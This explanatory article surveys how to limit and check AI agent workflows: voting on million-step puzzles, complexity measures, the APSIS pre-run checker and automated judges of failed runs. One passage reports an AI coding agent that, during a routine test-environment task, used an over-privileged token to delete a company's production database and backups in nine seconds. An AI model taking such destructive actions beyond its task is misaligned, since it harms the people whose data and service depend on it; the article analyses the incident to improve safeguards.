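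The 96% is less impressive than it looks because, in comparable runs without interference, successful depth-2 runs averaged only 1.3 visits to subtasks, so there was little to redirect. Depth 3 is a fairer test, because the two kinds of graph had similar numbers of visits (4.6 and 5.7) and their results still differed greatly. Gharzeddine and Saab suggest that simple, general criteria are less brittle than ones written for a particular task. On chores, successful runs used slightly fewer tool calls under redirection, probably because the interference made some of the longer runs fail, which removed them from the average. Gharzeddine and Saab report no such test for the single loop or the dependency graph, so the results don't show that returns make a workflow more robust than those designs.

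A wrong step in these simulated settings mostly wastes time, whereas a random jump to the payment step in the refund workflow would send money.

### A vote at every one of a million steps

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) left no routing to the model. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that made one mistake in every thousand moves would make about a thousand mistakes, and a single mistake counts as failure.

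Meyerson and colleagues used a new agent for each move. The agent received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no other history, and returned the next move and the resulting position. Ordinary code passed the new position to the next agent. This removes the history of earlier mistakes, which lowered accuracy in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, but an agent can still make a new mistake on any of the million moves.

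Voting deals with those. For each move, the software collects answers until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is correct with probability p and all the wrong votes go to one rival answer, which is the worst case, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.999, the chance of an error per move is one in a thousand with a lead of one vote, about one in a million with a lead of two, and about one in a billion with a lead of three. The chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error is practically zero with a lead of one, 35% with two and 99.9% with three. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three. If p were 0.99, the chance of finishing without an error would be 34% with a lead of three and 99% with a lead of four.

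The system made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode. Most moves needed the minimum of three votes, so the total was somewhat more than three million votes. The required lead in votes grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer puzzle would need only a few more votes per move.

The calculation depends on votes being wrong independently, but some moves were harder than others for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens and asking again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. The main benefit of discarding answers was that fewer moves got two wrong votes at the start. Repairing badly formatted answers instead, as many developers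 would, left more of these shared errors.

Each step must be small because votes count together only if they match exactly. If each vote covered a block of 100 moves, an agent at p = 0.99 would get the whole block right only 37% of the time, and two agents that went wrong would rarely go wrong in the same way. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, reaching the same lead would cost about 2.7 times as much with blocks of 100 moves as with single moves, and about 23,000 times as much with blocks of 1,000.

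The steps also have to be known in advance. The prompt contained a strategy that solves the puzzle, so the agents only had to carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could do the same, and that their experiment tests execution rather than the ability to find a plan. Because the correct moves were known, they could measure the error rate on a sample of moves before the full run and use it to choose the model and the lead. An agent looking for a bug doesn't know how many steps it needs or what the next one is. *LEAD* (2026) tests one-step agents as a baseline on the Towers of Hanoi and on a puzzle about swapping coloured pieces. Both puzzles have known solutions, so neither shows whether the approach works for open-ended tasks.

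Voting compares answers instead of checking them, so it is safe only if the correct answer is the most likely one. It can fail even when routing a refund request, where there are just three possible answers and they are easy to compare. Suppose the shop's policy is unclear about faulty toasters, and the model chooses correctly only 40% of the time and refuses the refund the other 60%. If voting continued until one answer led by three votes, the chance of a correct decision would fall to 23%, and the margin would make the wrong refusal look well supported.

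## Fifty-two complexity measures tested on real applications

A limit on complexity is useful only if workflows that score higher on the chosen measure tend to have more problems. Some of a workflow's branches appear in its graph or code, but developers also write branches in plain language in the prompts they give the model. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HECATE, a tool that measures code and prompts together. The paper compares 52 measures with the repair histories of real applications.

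### Branches in the prompt

Xu and colleagues work through a simplified prompt from gpt-pilot, a coding application. It casts the model as a senior developer and gives five instructions, which in paraphrase are:

- If the code has syntax errors, fix them.
- If tests fail, work out why and propose a fix.
- If the logic is right but the style is poor, suggest improvements.
- Never change the database's structure without approval.
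- Always explain the work.

The first three instructions are conditional rules, and the last two are invariants, which always apply. HECATE calculates the share of instructions that contain a word such as "if", "when" or "unless", which here is three out of five, or 60%.

Three if-statements in a row would have a cyclomatic complexity of 4 and allow 8 paths as code, but in the prompt they are text in one model call, so a code measure doesn't count them. Similarly, if one model call with a longer prompt replaced the refund workflow's routing node and three actions, the graph would have 4 nodes and 3 edges, and its complexity would fall from 3 to 1. A limit on code complexity alone would encourage this change, even though the customer could still receive a refund, a refusal or a referral to a person.

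Branches in a prompt are also less clearly defined than branches in code. If a syntax error makes the tests fail, the first two rules both apply, and the prompt doesn't specify their order. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that searching for keywords can miss implicit conditions. For example, "Refund faulty goods and refuse late requests" contains two branches but none of the keywords.

### The effect of size

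Most complexity measures rise with code length, and longer code has more bugs because there is more of it. A measure can therefore seem to predict bugs when it only reflects length. *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel, 1999) illustrates this with an invented set of 220 classes, which are units of code that bundle data with the functions that use it. A class has high coupling if it depends heavily on other classes.

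| | Faulty classes, high coupling | Faulty classes, low coupling |
|---|---|---|
| All classes | 91 of 110 (83%) | 19 of 110 (17%) |
| Large classes only | 90 of 99 (91%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Small classes only | 1 of 11 (9%) | 9 of 99 (9%) |

Coupling makes no difference among classes of similar size, although it looks dangerous in the top row. El Emam and colleagues then examined 174 real classes from a telecommunications framework. Several measures, including the total cyclomatic complexity of a class's functions, were associated with faults at first, but none were after the researchers controlled for size.

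Cyclomatic complexity is especially hard to separate from length. *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) reports about one decision for every four executable lines in one long-established library. The two counts were so closely related (adjusted R² of 0.925) that either could nearly replace the other, although the analysis forced the fitted line through zero, which tends to inflate R².

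One reasonable objection to removing the effect of size, made in *How Scale Affects Structure in Java Programs* (2015), is that more coupling usually requires more code, so it makes little sense to ask what happens when coupling rises and length stays fixed. If complexity leads to longer code and longer code leads to faults, controlling for length hides part of the harm that complexity does. In *Does class size matter?*, Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021) looked for this indirect effect in 23 software systems. Only one of seven measures showed it consistently, and the results for most of the others varied between systems. They advise developers to test for it in their own data.

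The objection matters less for choosing a limit than for explaining why software fails. Counting lines takes almost no effort, so a complexity measure is worth using only if it provides information that the line count doesn't.

### Ten measures that passed

Xu and colleagues studied 118 components from 18 open-source repositories. A component is a piece of code, typically a class, that connects a prompt to tools. Half of the components had 200 lines or fewer. The researchers used each component's change history to measure three outcomes: how many of its elements had needed at least two bug fixes, how many different months it was changed in, and how many people had changed it.

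To remove the effect of size, they used partial correlation. If m is the measure, o the outcome and s the size, the formula is

(r_mo − r_ms × r_os) / √((1 − r_ms²) × (1 − r_os²))

where each r is the correlation between two of them. Xu and colleagues correlated ranks, not raw values, so a few huge components could not dominate.

Cyclomatic complexity had an average correlation of 0.39 with the three outcomes, but a correlation of 0.87 with size. After adjusting for size, its correlation with the outcomes fell to 0.06. These figures imply that size alone had a correlation of about 0.42 with maintenance, slightly higher than that of cyclomatic complexity.

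A measure passed if its correlation with each of the three outcomes was statistically significant, which required a correlation of at least 0.18. Ten of the 52 passed. The table shows their average correlations, with cyclomatic complexity for comparison. The last column comes from a later check on 20 components from six other repositories.

| What the measure counts | Before removing size | After removing size | Unseen components, size removed |
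|---|---|---|---|
| Memory attributes | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Places in the code that call the model | 0.38 | 0.38 | Not positive |
| All attributes used while running | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Functions a class contains or calls | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Places where code inserts values into prompts | 0.44 | 0.27 | Not positive |
| Share of instructions that are conditional | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
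| Code symbols (two related measures) | 0.47 | 0.25 and 0.24 | Negative |
| Prompt templates | 0.44 | 0.23 | Not positive |
| Instructions with compound conditions | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.39 | 0.06 | Negative |

An attribute is a named value that a component stores, and HECATE classes it as memory if its name contains a word such as "memory", "history" or "cache". Xu and colleagues conclude that the useful measures count distinct things a developer has to keep track of, while most of the measures that failed capture volume or style.

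By itself, the number of places that call the model predicts maintenance no better than cyclomatic complexity does (0.38 against 0.39). But it hardly overlaps with size, so it adds information to a line count. Like UiPath's count of activities, it is a poor measure of how long a run is, because a call inside a loop counts only once.

The prompt measures kept their effect when Xu and colleagues also controlled for the number of attributes. The share of conditional instructions scored 0.27 and branches per line of code only 0.06, so branches in the prompt do seem to carry separate information. But the 0.27 depends on which components are in the sample. Xu and colleagues had excluded components with fewer than 50 lines, and other cutoffs gave figures from 0.06 to 0.31. The range for memory attributes was much narrower, from 0.35 to 0.45.

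Some features that sound risky had no such association. The number of tools scored 0.01, and the number of "must", "never" and "always" clauses scored −0.17. A complexity limit that counted the rule against changing the database would therefore discourage a useful safeguard.

Small changes in definition could reverse a result. Counting every attribute used at run time gave a correlation of 0.33, but counting only those set when the component starts gave −0.20. The variety of words in a prompt should also have passed the stated test, as an eleventh measure, because it had a significant negative correlation with all three outcomes. Cyclomatic complexity still had a correlation of 0.19 with repeated bug fixes, the outcome closest to failure, but it lost its effect on the other two outcomes, which reflect how often and how widely people worked on a component.

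### Twenty components from other repositories

The results for new repositories are encouraging for attributes but poor for most other measures. Xu and colleagues describe the two measures that held up best as the strongest from the main test. However, the count of places that call the model ranked second in that test, and it did not stay positive in the new repositories. They explain that newer frameworks wrap model calls in other functions, where HECATE doesn't detect them.

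With only 20 components, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, and none did. The correlation of 0.40 for memory attributes could reflect anything from no relationship to a strong one. Xu and colleagues call this check preliminary.

Even in the main test, the correlation of 0.40 is moderate. Given two components of the same size, the one with more memory attributes would have needed more maintenance roughly 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A team could reasonably use this measure to decide which components to review first, but not to reject a component.

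Age could also explain some of the correlation. An older component has had more time to change, gain contributors and accumulate attributes, but Xu and colleagues controlled only for size. The repairs may also have added some of the attributes, for instance if a developer fixed a bug by storing a history of messages.

More fundamentally, the outcome measured is the work developers put into a component, not whether its runs failed or did harm. A popular component attracts many contributors even if it works well, and an abandoned one may fail constantly without anyone repairing it. The sample also excludes applications built purely as graphs, such as those in LangGraph. Xu and colleagues suggest using HECATE as a "complexity gate" with project-specific thresholds, but they don't propose a number, and these correlations don't imply one.

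### From a correlation to a cutoff

Research on business process diagrams has come closer to setting a numerical limit. In *On the Correlation between Process Model Metrics and Errors*, Mendling, Neumann and van der Aalst (2007) ran automated checks on 2,003 diagrams drawn by practitioners and found formal errors, such as deadlocks, in 10.7%. Over half of the diagrams with more than 48 nodes had errors, and they proposed 48 as a candidate threshold, along with cutoffs for other measures. This is better evidence than UiPath gives for its default of 30 activities, although Mendling and colleagues did not separate the effects of the other measures from the effect of size.

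But a limit of 48 nodes would probably miss more than half of the faulty diagrams, which had 43 nodes on average. The error rate varied from 3.3% in a collection from the finance industry to 25.3% in one from consulting companies, so a single cutoff is unlikely to suit every organisation. A program can detect deadlocks directly, and size is a poor substitute where such a check exists.

Practitioners disagree about the number too. According to Column 2's *Process model comprehension*, a set of conference notes, the guidelines of Mendling, Reijers and van der Aalst (2009) recommend splitting any diagram with more than 50 elements. The note-taker thought a limit of 20 to 30 would be better and reports that Reijers agreed.

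*A Phased Workflow for Operating LLM-Based Coding Agents* (2026) notes that no established measures exist of whether agent workflows work well, and suggests candidates such as the success rate per session and how often a person has to correct the instructions. An operator of AI agents therefore has to define failure first (for example, a wrong refund or a case that a person had to redo) and then record it for every run, together with the complexity measure.

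A measure used to check a workflow before it runs has to be available before the run. The number of steps a run actually took is unsuitable, because failing runs often grow longer. The measure also has to vary between workflows. Zhang, Cherupattamoolayil and colleagues (2024), in *On the effectiveness of Large Language Models for GitHub Workflows*, calculated six measures for about 291,000 automated software-building workflows, after removing outliers. Cyclomatic complexity was 1 for 93% of them, so it could do little to separate good workflows from bad ones. The number of steps was more evenly spread.

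Suppose a company has 200 agent workflows of similar length and has run each of them five times. Comparing workflows of similar length stops the measure from taking credit for size. The company groups them by the number of conditional instructions in their prompts, with these invented results:

| Conditional instructions | Workflows | Runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 80 | 400 | 8 (2%) |
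| 4 to 6 | 60 | 300 | 15 (5%) |
| 7 to 9 | 40 | 200 | 24 (12%) |
| 10 or more | 20 | 100 | 30 (30%) |

If the failure rate were the same in every group, the company should drop the measure. Here it rises, and the cutoff depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let F be the cost of a false refusal (turning away a run that would have succeeded) and M the cost of a missed failure. Refusing a run is worthwhile if its chance of failure is above

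F / (F + M)

Suppose a false refusal costs $10 in staff time. If a missed failure costs $90, the break-even point is 10%, and the company should refuse workflows with seven or more conditional instructions. If a missed failure costs $30, the break-even point is 25%, and the cutoff moves up to ten. The total costs confirm this:

| Rule | Missed failures | False refusals | Total cost at $90 per failure | Total cost at $30 per failure |
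|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 77 | 0 | $6,930 | $2,310 |
| Refuse 10 or more | 47 | 70 | $4,930 | $2,110 |
| Refuse 7 or more | 23 | 246 | $4,530 | $3,150 |
| Refuse 4 or more | 8 | 531 | $6,030 | $5,550 |

The log holds 1,000 runs but covers only 200 workflows, and runs of the same workflow tend to share its faults. All 30 failures in the top group could come from six bad workflows out of 20, which would make the 30% an unreliable estimate. The company should also test the cutoff on workflows that weren't used to choose it. Mendling, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2012), in *Thresholds for error probability measures of business process models*, derived their thresholds from about 2,000 diagrams and tested them on 429 more from an Australian financial institution.

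Once the limit is in force, refused workflows produce no results, so the log no longer contains the data needed to judge whether the cutoff is too strict. Letting a small random share of them run would fix this, provided they can't do serious damage. The cutoff is also worth rechecking with each new model, since one that follows conditions more reliably may handle prompts that an older model could not.

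A cutoff that predicts failure well can still be bad design advice. El Emam and colleagues note that a design guideline needs evidence of a causal relationship, whereas prediction needs only an association. For example, a developer whose workflow has eight conditional instructions could meet a limit of seven by merging two of them into one long sentence, but the workflow would be as likely to fail as before.

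## APSIS: checking a workflow's structure before it runs

The research system that reportedly ran up a bill of $47,000 had only four agents, so a limit on complexity would probably not have stopped it. The alternative is to look for the fault itself, in this case a loop with no exit. In *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use the incident as the main example for APSIS, a program that searches for such faults before a workflow runs.

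### Where the $47,000 figure comes from

Teja Kusireddy, an engineer, first told the story on Medium. Goryachev's *When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days* (2026) notes that the website Tech Startups repeated it on 14 November 2025. ZenML's summary of the account, *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), attributes the system to GetOnStack, a company building a platform to prevent such failures, and warns that the story is also a product pitch.

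The reported weekly costs were $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658. Okodi, in *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*, attributes the rest of the $47,000 to infrastructure and computing costs that the original account did not itemise. None of these retellings includes an invoice or a log.

Later writers added details. In *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, Anhaia writes that Kusireddy's article mentions four agents without describing their roles. Anhaia found the roles of analysis and verification in the Tech Startups report, and Okodi calls those roles illustrative. Chen and colleagues use the same roles in what they present as the loop's source code. They also write that the run should have cost less than $50, but their source, Anhaia, gives $50 only as an example of a cap that would have helped.

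Anhaia recommends stopping a run when an agent sends the same request twice, because the verifier supposedly kept asking for the same clarification. But in Okodi's version, each round produced new text and new questions, so software looking for exact repeats would have found none. The loop is plausible, but the only source for its cost is a company with a product to sell.

### The wiring of an endless loop

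Chen and colleagues' version has three steps. Research passes its results to analysis, analysis passes its results to verification, and verification always leads back to analysis. Each step works properly on its own, and LangGraph compiles the workflow without an error.

LangGraph's own step limit would stop this workflow, although Chen and colleagues write that it would never halt. The default limit in the JavaScript version is 25 super-steps, enough for one research step and twelve rounds of analysis and verification. The actual system may have had no such limit. Its agents exchanged messages directly, and none of the accounts includes its code, so nobody can check whether APSIS would have caught the fault.

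### One graph for six frameworks

A general code checker processes a LangGraph program as a series of function calls that add nodes and edges, but doesn't reconstruct the graph those calls build. APSIS has a separate translator for each of six frameworks, including LangGraph and Microsoft's Agent Framework. Each translator reads the workflow after the framework has assembled it, without running it, and converts it into a common format so that the same rules can check workflows from all six.

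In the common format, every node has a kind, such as agent, tool, router, human approval or end. Every edge has a kind too, because an edge may pass data, hand over control or give an agent a tool. Labels record behaviour that the edges can't show, such as which inputs a step needs before it can start and what happens when two steps write to the same data.

In the earlier example, two parallel agents report on a toaster delivery. If both write to a "delivery status" field that keeps only the last value, one report is lost. A field that collects values in a list keeps both. The two designs have identical arrows, so APSIS needs the label to tell them apart. It warns when two steps that might run at the same time write to a field that keeps only the last value.

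The published definition of "might run at the same time" is crude, because it covers any two steps where neither can reach the other by following the arrows. In the refund workflow, the refund and the refusal can't reach each other, so APSIS would raise an alarm if both wrote to the same field, even though only one of them ever runs. If the developer added the loop for customers who object, each action could reach the other through it, so the two would no longer meet the definition, even if they ran in parallel. The program itself may be more precise, since Chen and colleagues adapt some definitions to how each framework schedules steps.

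### The runaway-loop rule by hand

APSIS has twelve rules, and the one for endless loops looks for a set of steps that meets three conditions:

- Every step in the set can reach every other, and no further step could join the set.
- The set has at least two steps, or a single step with an arrow back to itself.
- The set has no suitable exit.

Applying the rule to the three-step example starts with listing what each step can reach.

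| Step | Steps it can reach |
|---|---|
| Research | Analysis, verification |
| Analysis | Verification, analysis |
| Verification | Analysis, verification |

No arrow leads back to research, so it forms a set by itself. It has no arrow to itself, so it is not a loop. Analysis and verification can reach each other, so they form a set of two. Each step's only outgoing arrow leads to the other. All three conditions hold, so APSIS reports the pair as a loop with no exit.

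The developer can repair the workflow by letting the verification step pass approved work to the end. Analysis and verification still form a loop, but the workflow can now leave it.

The refund workflow with the objection loop also passes. Its order lookup, routing, three actions and reply can all reach one another, and the run can end after the reply. The three conditions don't depend on how many times a run can repeat the loop, so a cap of three rounds and a cap of three thousand give the same result.

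What counts as an exit depends on the framework. In a visual builder, the loop must contain a dedicated loop node. In a framework where steps start when their data arrives, an arrow leading out of the loop is enough.

### Testing APSIS on known bugs

Chen and colleagues gathered 861 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 frameworks. They classed 783 of them as workflow bugs, which are faults in the wiring rather than in the settings, the software environment or the model's answers. About a quarter of these bugs were visible in the nodes and edges alone, such as a route to a step that doesn't exist. That share ranged from 16% for Microsoft's Agent Framework to 49% for Haystack. The other three-quarters depended on how steps behave, as in the delivery status example.

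These shares don't measure how often faulty workflow structure makes agents fail, because the collection contains only faults that a pre-run check could find in principle. A report counted as a workflow bug only if the graphs of the broken and repaired versions differed in a way that software could detect without running them. A failure caused by an agent misreading a refund request, for example, would be excluded.

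The test used 135 reproducible bugs with accepted fixes. Each bug supplied a broken workflow, which APSIS should flag, and a repaired one, which it should pass. The published rates imply that APSIS flagged 113 of the broken workflows (84%) and 11 of the repaired ones (8%), so 91% of its warnings were correct. APSIS took a median of 0.7 seconds per workflow.

| Checker | Broken workflows flagged | Repaired workflows flagged |
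|---|---|---|
| The frameworks' own checks | 0% | 0% |
| CodeQL, a general code checker | 7% | 3% |
| CodeQL, extended to read workflow graphs | 17% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 88% | 67% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

The frameworks' own checks may have found none of the bugs partly because developers have little reason to report a fault that the framework has already flagged. The three language models found about as many bugs as APSIS, but they also flagged half to two-thirds of the repaired workflows. Some of those alarms may have been about other, real faults. The models found only 39% to 44% of the bugs when Chen and colleagues also required them to name the right category of fault.

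Chen and colleagues tested APSIS against a looser standard, counting any warning about a broken workflow as a success, whichever rule produced it. This may explain why APSIS still flagged 78% of the faults in agents' roles and human approvals with only its structural rules, even though they describe this category as the least visible in the structure. Still, most warnings probably concerned the right bug, since few remained after the repair.

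The structural rules found 50% of all the bugs and 24% of those that make a workflow stall or never end. The full set of rules found 81% of the latter. Much of the difference came from labels that show which inputs a step requires, which mainly help find steps that can never start. Loops with no exit, like the one in the example, may therefore be a small share of these bugs.

APSIS missed 22 bugs. Eight were among the 33 LangGraph workflows, its worst result for any framework, and Chen and colleagues don't explain why.

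The 91% would also be lower in ordinary use, because half of the workflows in the test were broken. If a company checks 1,000 workflows and 50 have a bug of this kind, the same rates would give about 42 correct warnings and 77 false alarms, so only 35% of the warnings would be correct. Developers could review 119 warnings, but a rule that blocked every flagged workflow would mostly block sound ones.

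### Step limits that never take effect

Chen and colleagues drew the rules and the test workflows from the same collection of reports, so finding new bugs is better evidence than the test results that APSIS works on other projects. They ran it on more than 40 open-source projects and found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 code repositories. Maintainers had fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. The paper gives no count of false alarms on these projects.

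About half of the new bugs involved shared data. One was in an example workflow from NVIDIA that splits a batch of work among parallel steps. The steps all write their summaries to a single list, with no rule for merging them. When two steps finish together, either one summary overwrites the other or the run crashes. This happens only when the batch is large enough to need several steps at once, so a developer who tests the example on a small batch wouldn't see the problem.

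Only five of the bugs concerned runs that stall or never end, but two of those were broken limits. In a project called DATAGEN, the developer had written a check on the number of steps, but the run could never reach it, so the loop had no limit. In another, the count of a sub-agent's failures kept resetting to zero, so it never reached its cap. A person reading either program would see a limit and might assume it worked. An ordinary test wouldn't reveal the fault unless a run went on long enough to need the limit. Confirming that a run-time limit can take effect is perhaps the most useful thing a pre-run check can do about long runs.

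### Listing every path

The pre-run check in Ema's agent builder examines a workflow one path at a time. If an earlier step's output determines whether later steps run, the software creates a separate path for each possible value of that output.

For each path, the software supplies dummy inputs, simulates a result from each step and checks for the required outputs. If the developer of the refund workflow forgot to connect the step that refers a case to a person with the step that writes the reply, the referral path would fail because it produces no reply. The refund and refusal paths would still pass. By default, Ema won't save a workflow with such an error, and it repeats the check before each run.

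The check makes no calls to databases or outside services. It also chooses the routing step's answer itself, so a routing step that sends one request in twenty the wrong way would still pass.

The number of paths grows quickly when branches follow one another. Ten branch points in a row, each with three actions that lead on to the next, give

3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths

At a thousand paths a second, the check would take about a minute. Twenty such branch points would produce about 3.5 billion paths, and checking them would take about 40 days.

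An uncapped cycle would make the list endless, which is probably why Ema rejects cycles. The developer of the refund workflow could pass the check by writing out the loop's steps three times, which would give 39 paths.

APSIS's loop rule avoids this growth because it depends only on which steps can reach which others. Software can work that out by marking each step once, however many paths lead to it. The workflow with ten branch points has 59,049 paths but only 41 steps, counting the end, and 60 arrows. However, some faults need a particular combination of choices, such as an output that is missing only if a run skips two optional steps. A list of paths can reveal these faults, but knowing which steps can reach which others isn't enough to find them.

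### Exits that the model never takes

In the repaired version of the analysis loop, the verifier can approve the work and end the run. Whether it does depends on the model, and the graph is the same either way. If the verifier approves half of the drafts it sees, about one run in 4,000 is still going after twelve rounds. If it approves 5% of them, more than half of runs are still going. If it is instructed to reject anything imperfect, it may never approve a draft.

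Chen and colleagues recognise that this differs from older business software, where the designer writes the condition for leaving a loop. One of the 36 new bugs they found was a loop that ended only when the model set a flag, with no other limit. So APSIS can sometimes report that a loop with an exit still needs a cap. It can't predict whether the model will set the flag. If the model doesn't set it, only a limit during the run can stop the loop.

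Chen and colleagues also cite Cognition's coding agent Devin, which reportedly spent more than a day on a deployment task it could not complete. They describe this as the kind of inescapable loop their rule detects. But if Devin worked like most agents, its loop had an exit, because the model could have ended the run at any point by giving a final answer.

The same problem applies to any workflow that the model improvises. Before the run, APSIS would have only the basic loop of model calls and tool calls to inspect, which has an exit whatever the task. If the model drafts the whole workflow first, APSIS could check the draft, and the 0.7-second delay would hardly matter. In many workflows, only some destinations depend on the run. When APSIS can't determine where an arrow might lead, it treats the arrow as unsafe, so workflows that are more improvised are likely to produce more false alarms.

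### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A short run can do more damage than an endless loop. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent deleted the backups in the same call to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider, and that this took nine seconds. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment and misused a token with full access.

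Accounts differ on how much was lost. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, lists significant data loss and a 30-hour outage. Chen and colleagues write that the data could be recovered from an internal snapshot the agent had no information about.

The deletion took a single call, so any step limit high enough for the agent to do its task could also have allowed the deletion. A complexity limit wouldn't have helped either, since one call adds no branches.

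Chen and colleagues use the case to argue for checks like APSIS, and blame the token's excessive access and the lack of a confirmation step. But none of their published rules would flag a destructive tool that an agent can use without approval. Their rule on excessive permissions covers only agents that are meant to coordinate others but also have tools of their own. Their rule on human approvals checks only whether existing approvals come in a sensible order, so it can't flag a workflow that has none.

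A different pre-run check could have helped, in which software listed the credentials the agent could reach and tested what each one allowed. An agent doing routine work in a test environment should not have access to a token that can delete the main database, however few steps the work takes.

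## Reviewing long runs: automated judges and people

Restricting an agent's credentials narrows what it can do, but a reviewer still has to judge how it uses its remaining access. The reviewer may be a language model that reads the log of a run, or a person who approves individual actions. If long runs are harder to review, that is a reason to limit them even when the agent makes no more errors per step than in short runs.

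### Finding the fatal step in a log

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the logs of 869 failed runs and asked which step had caused each failure. As in Who&When, the models had to find the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, and their answer had to match the human label exactly. Existing methods found the right step in 35% to 50% of the shortest runs and in fewer than 15% of the longest.

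The table shows the results by task. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average of the seven models given only a prompt and the log. TRAJDEBUG is the researchers' own method.

| Failed runs | Average steps | Gemini 3.1 Pro | TRAJDEBUG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions, CaptainAgent teams (Who&When) | 9 | 47% | 48% |
| Research questions (GAIA) | 29 | 31% | 39% |
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 29 | 53% | 53% |
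| Research questions, Magentic-One (Who&When) | 52 | 21% | 22% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 52 | 32% | 26% |
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 60 | 19% | 26% |
| Coding (SWE-Bench Pro) | 120 | 17% | 24% |

Accuracy tends to fall as runs get longer, but the long and short runs also come from different tasks. The GAIA and customer service runs are about equally long, yet Gemini's accuracy on them differs by 22 points. Gemini was also more accurate on customer service runs than on research runs a third as long.

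Identifying the exact step also gets harder as a log grows. Picking a step at random would succeed 11% of the time in a nine-step run and less than 1% of the time in a 120-step run. Gemini did about four times better than chance on the shortest runs and about twenty times better on the coding runs. When any of the three steps before the labelled one also counted as correct, it scored 63% on the shortest runs and 23% on the coding runs. The gap is still large, though the four accepted steps cover almost half of a nine-step run.

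The judges may not have seen all of the longest logs. Qi and colleagues cut each step to 2,048 characters and gave the prompted models at most 16,384 tokens per run. At roughly four characters per token, that leaves about 550 characters for each step of a 120-step run. Keeping more of each step did not improve accuracy. But if the limit for the whole run stayed the same, longer steps would have left room for fewer of them, so that test doesn't show whether the missing text mattered.

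Their own method saves space by keeping nearby steps in detail and summarising distant ones. It then searches the run for claims that conflict with the instructions or with earlier results, and must quote both sides of each conflict. It groups repeated versions of the same mistake, discards those that the agent repaired with little effort or that had no effect, and chooses the fatal step from what remains. With the same underlying model, this raised average accuracy from 26% to 34%. On the longest runs, accuracy stayed above 20%, while the best alternative reached about 14%. Replacing the summaries with truncation cut accuracy on the customer service and coding runs from 39% to 18%, which suggests that some of the difficulty with long runs lies in fitting the record into the model's input. The method used about 1.4 million tokens per run, 40 times as many as a single prompt.

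Longer runs also contain more mistakes besides the fatal one. In a sample of 50 failed runs, three annotators found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run, and the number per run rose with the run's length. Of the 331 non-fatal errors, the agents later repaired 62%, another 31% lasted until the end, and the rest had no effect. So agents repair many of their mistakes even in runs that fail, which the study of 95 failed runs could not show. These percentages are rough because the annotators often disagreed about what happened to an error.

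People also had more trouble with the long runs. Three annotators labelled each of the new customer service and coding runs. Their agreement was 0.91 on customer service and 0.67 on coding, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The coding figure overstates their agreement, because it excludes the 24 runs, out of an original 110, in which no two annotators chose the same step. The annotators also had more help than the automated judges, since they could see which tests had failed and which step each of three models had suggested. However, code is harder to read than a conversation about a flight, so this comparison also mixes the effects of length and subject.

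An imprecise judge can still be useful. TRAJDEBUG's answer was within five steps of the labeled step 73% of the time, which is close enough to show a developer where to start reading. Qi and colleagues also used it to diagnose failures on a third of a set of tasks, then added its advice to the agent's instructions for the rest. Going by the published percentages, the agent completed 148 of the remaining 176 tasks with this advice and 138 without it. With advice from a judge that received only a prompt and the log, it completed 140.

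### Choosing the better of two runs

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, an easier test than finding one step in a hundred. It has 1,171 pairs of runs, and both runs in a pair attempt the same task with the same tools. The judge only has to pick the better run. Guessing would score 50%, and the best judge averaged 70%.

The judges' accuracy was fairly stable up to about 4,000 tokens of input. It dropped sharply beyond 32,000 tokens, where several judges did worse than guessing. Accuracy fell most steeply for language models that read both runs at once, which roughly doubles the text, and more gradually for models that score each run separately. StepShield, another benchmark for automated monitors of agents, shows a similar decline with length.

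The result beyond 32,000 tokens probably rests on few pairs. No single run in the benchmark reaches 30,000 tokens, so only the combined length of a pair can exceed 32,000. Even in the group with the longest runs, a pair averages about 13,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a judge that always chose the first run would score 50%. A score below 50% implies that the judge prefers the worse run, unless the small number of pairs explains it.

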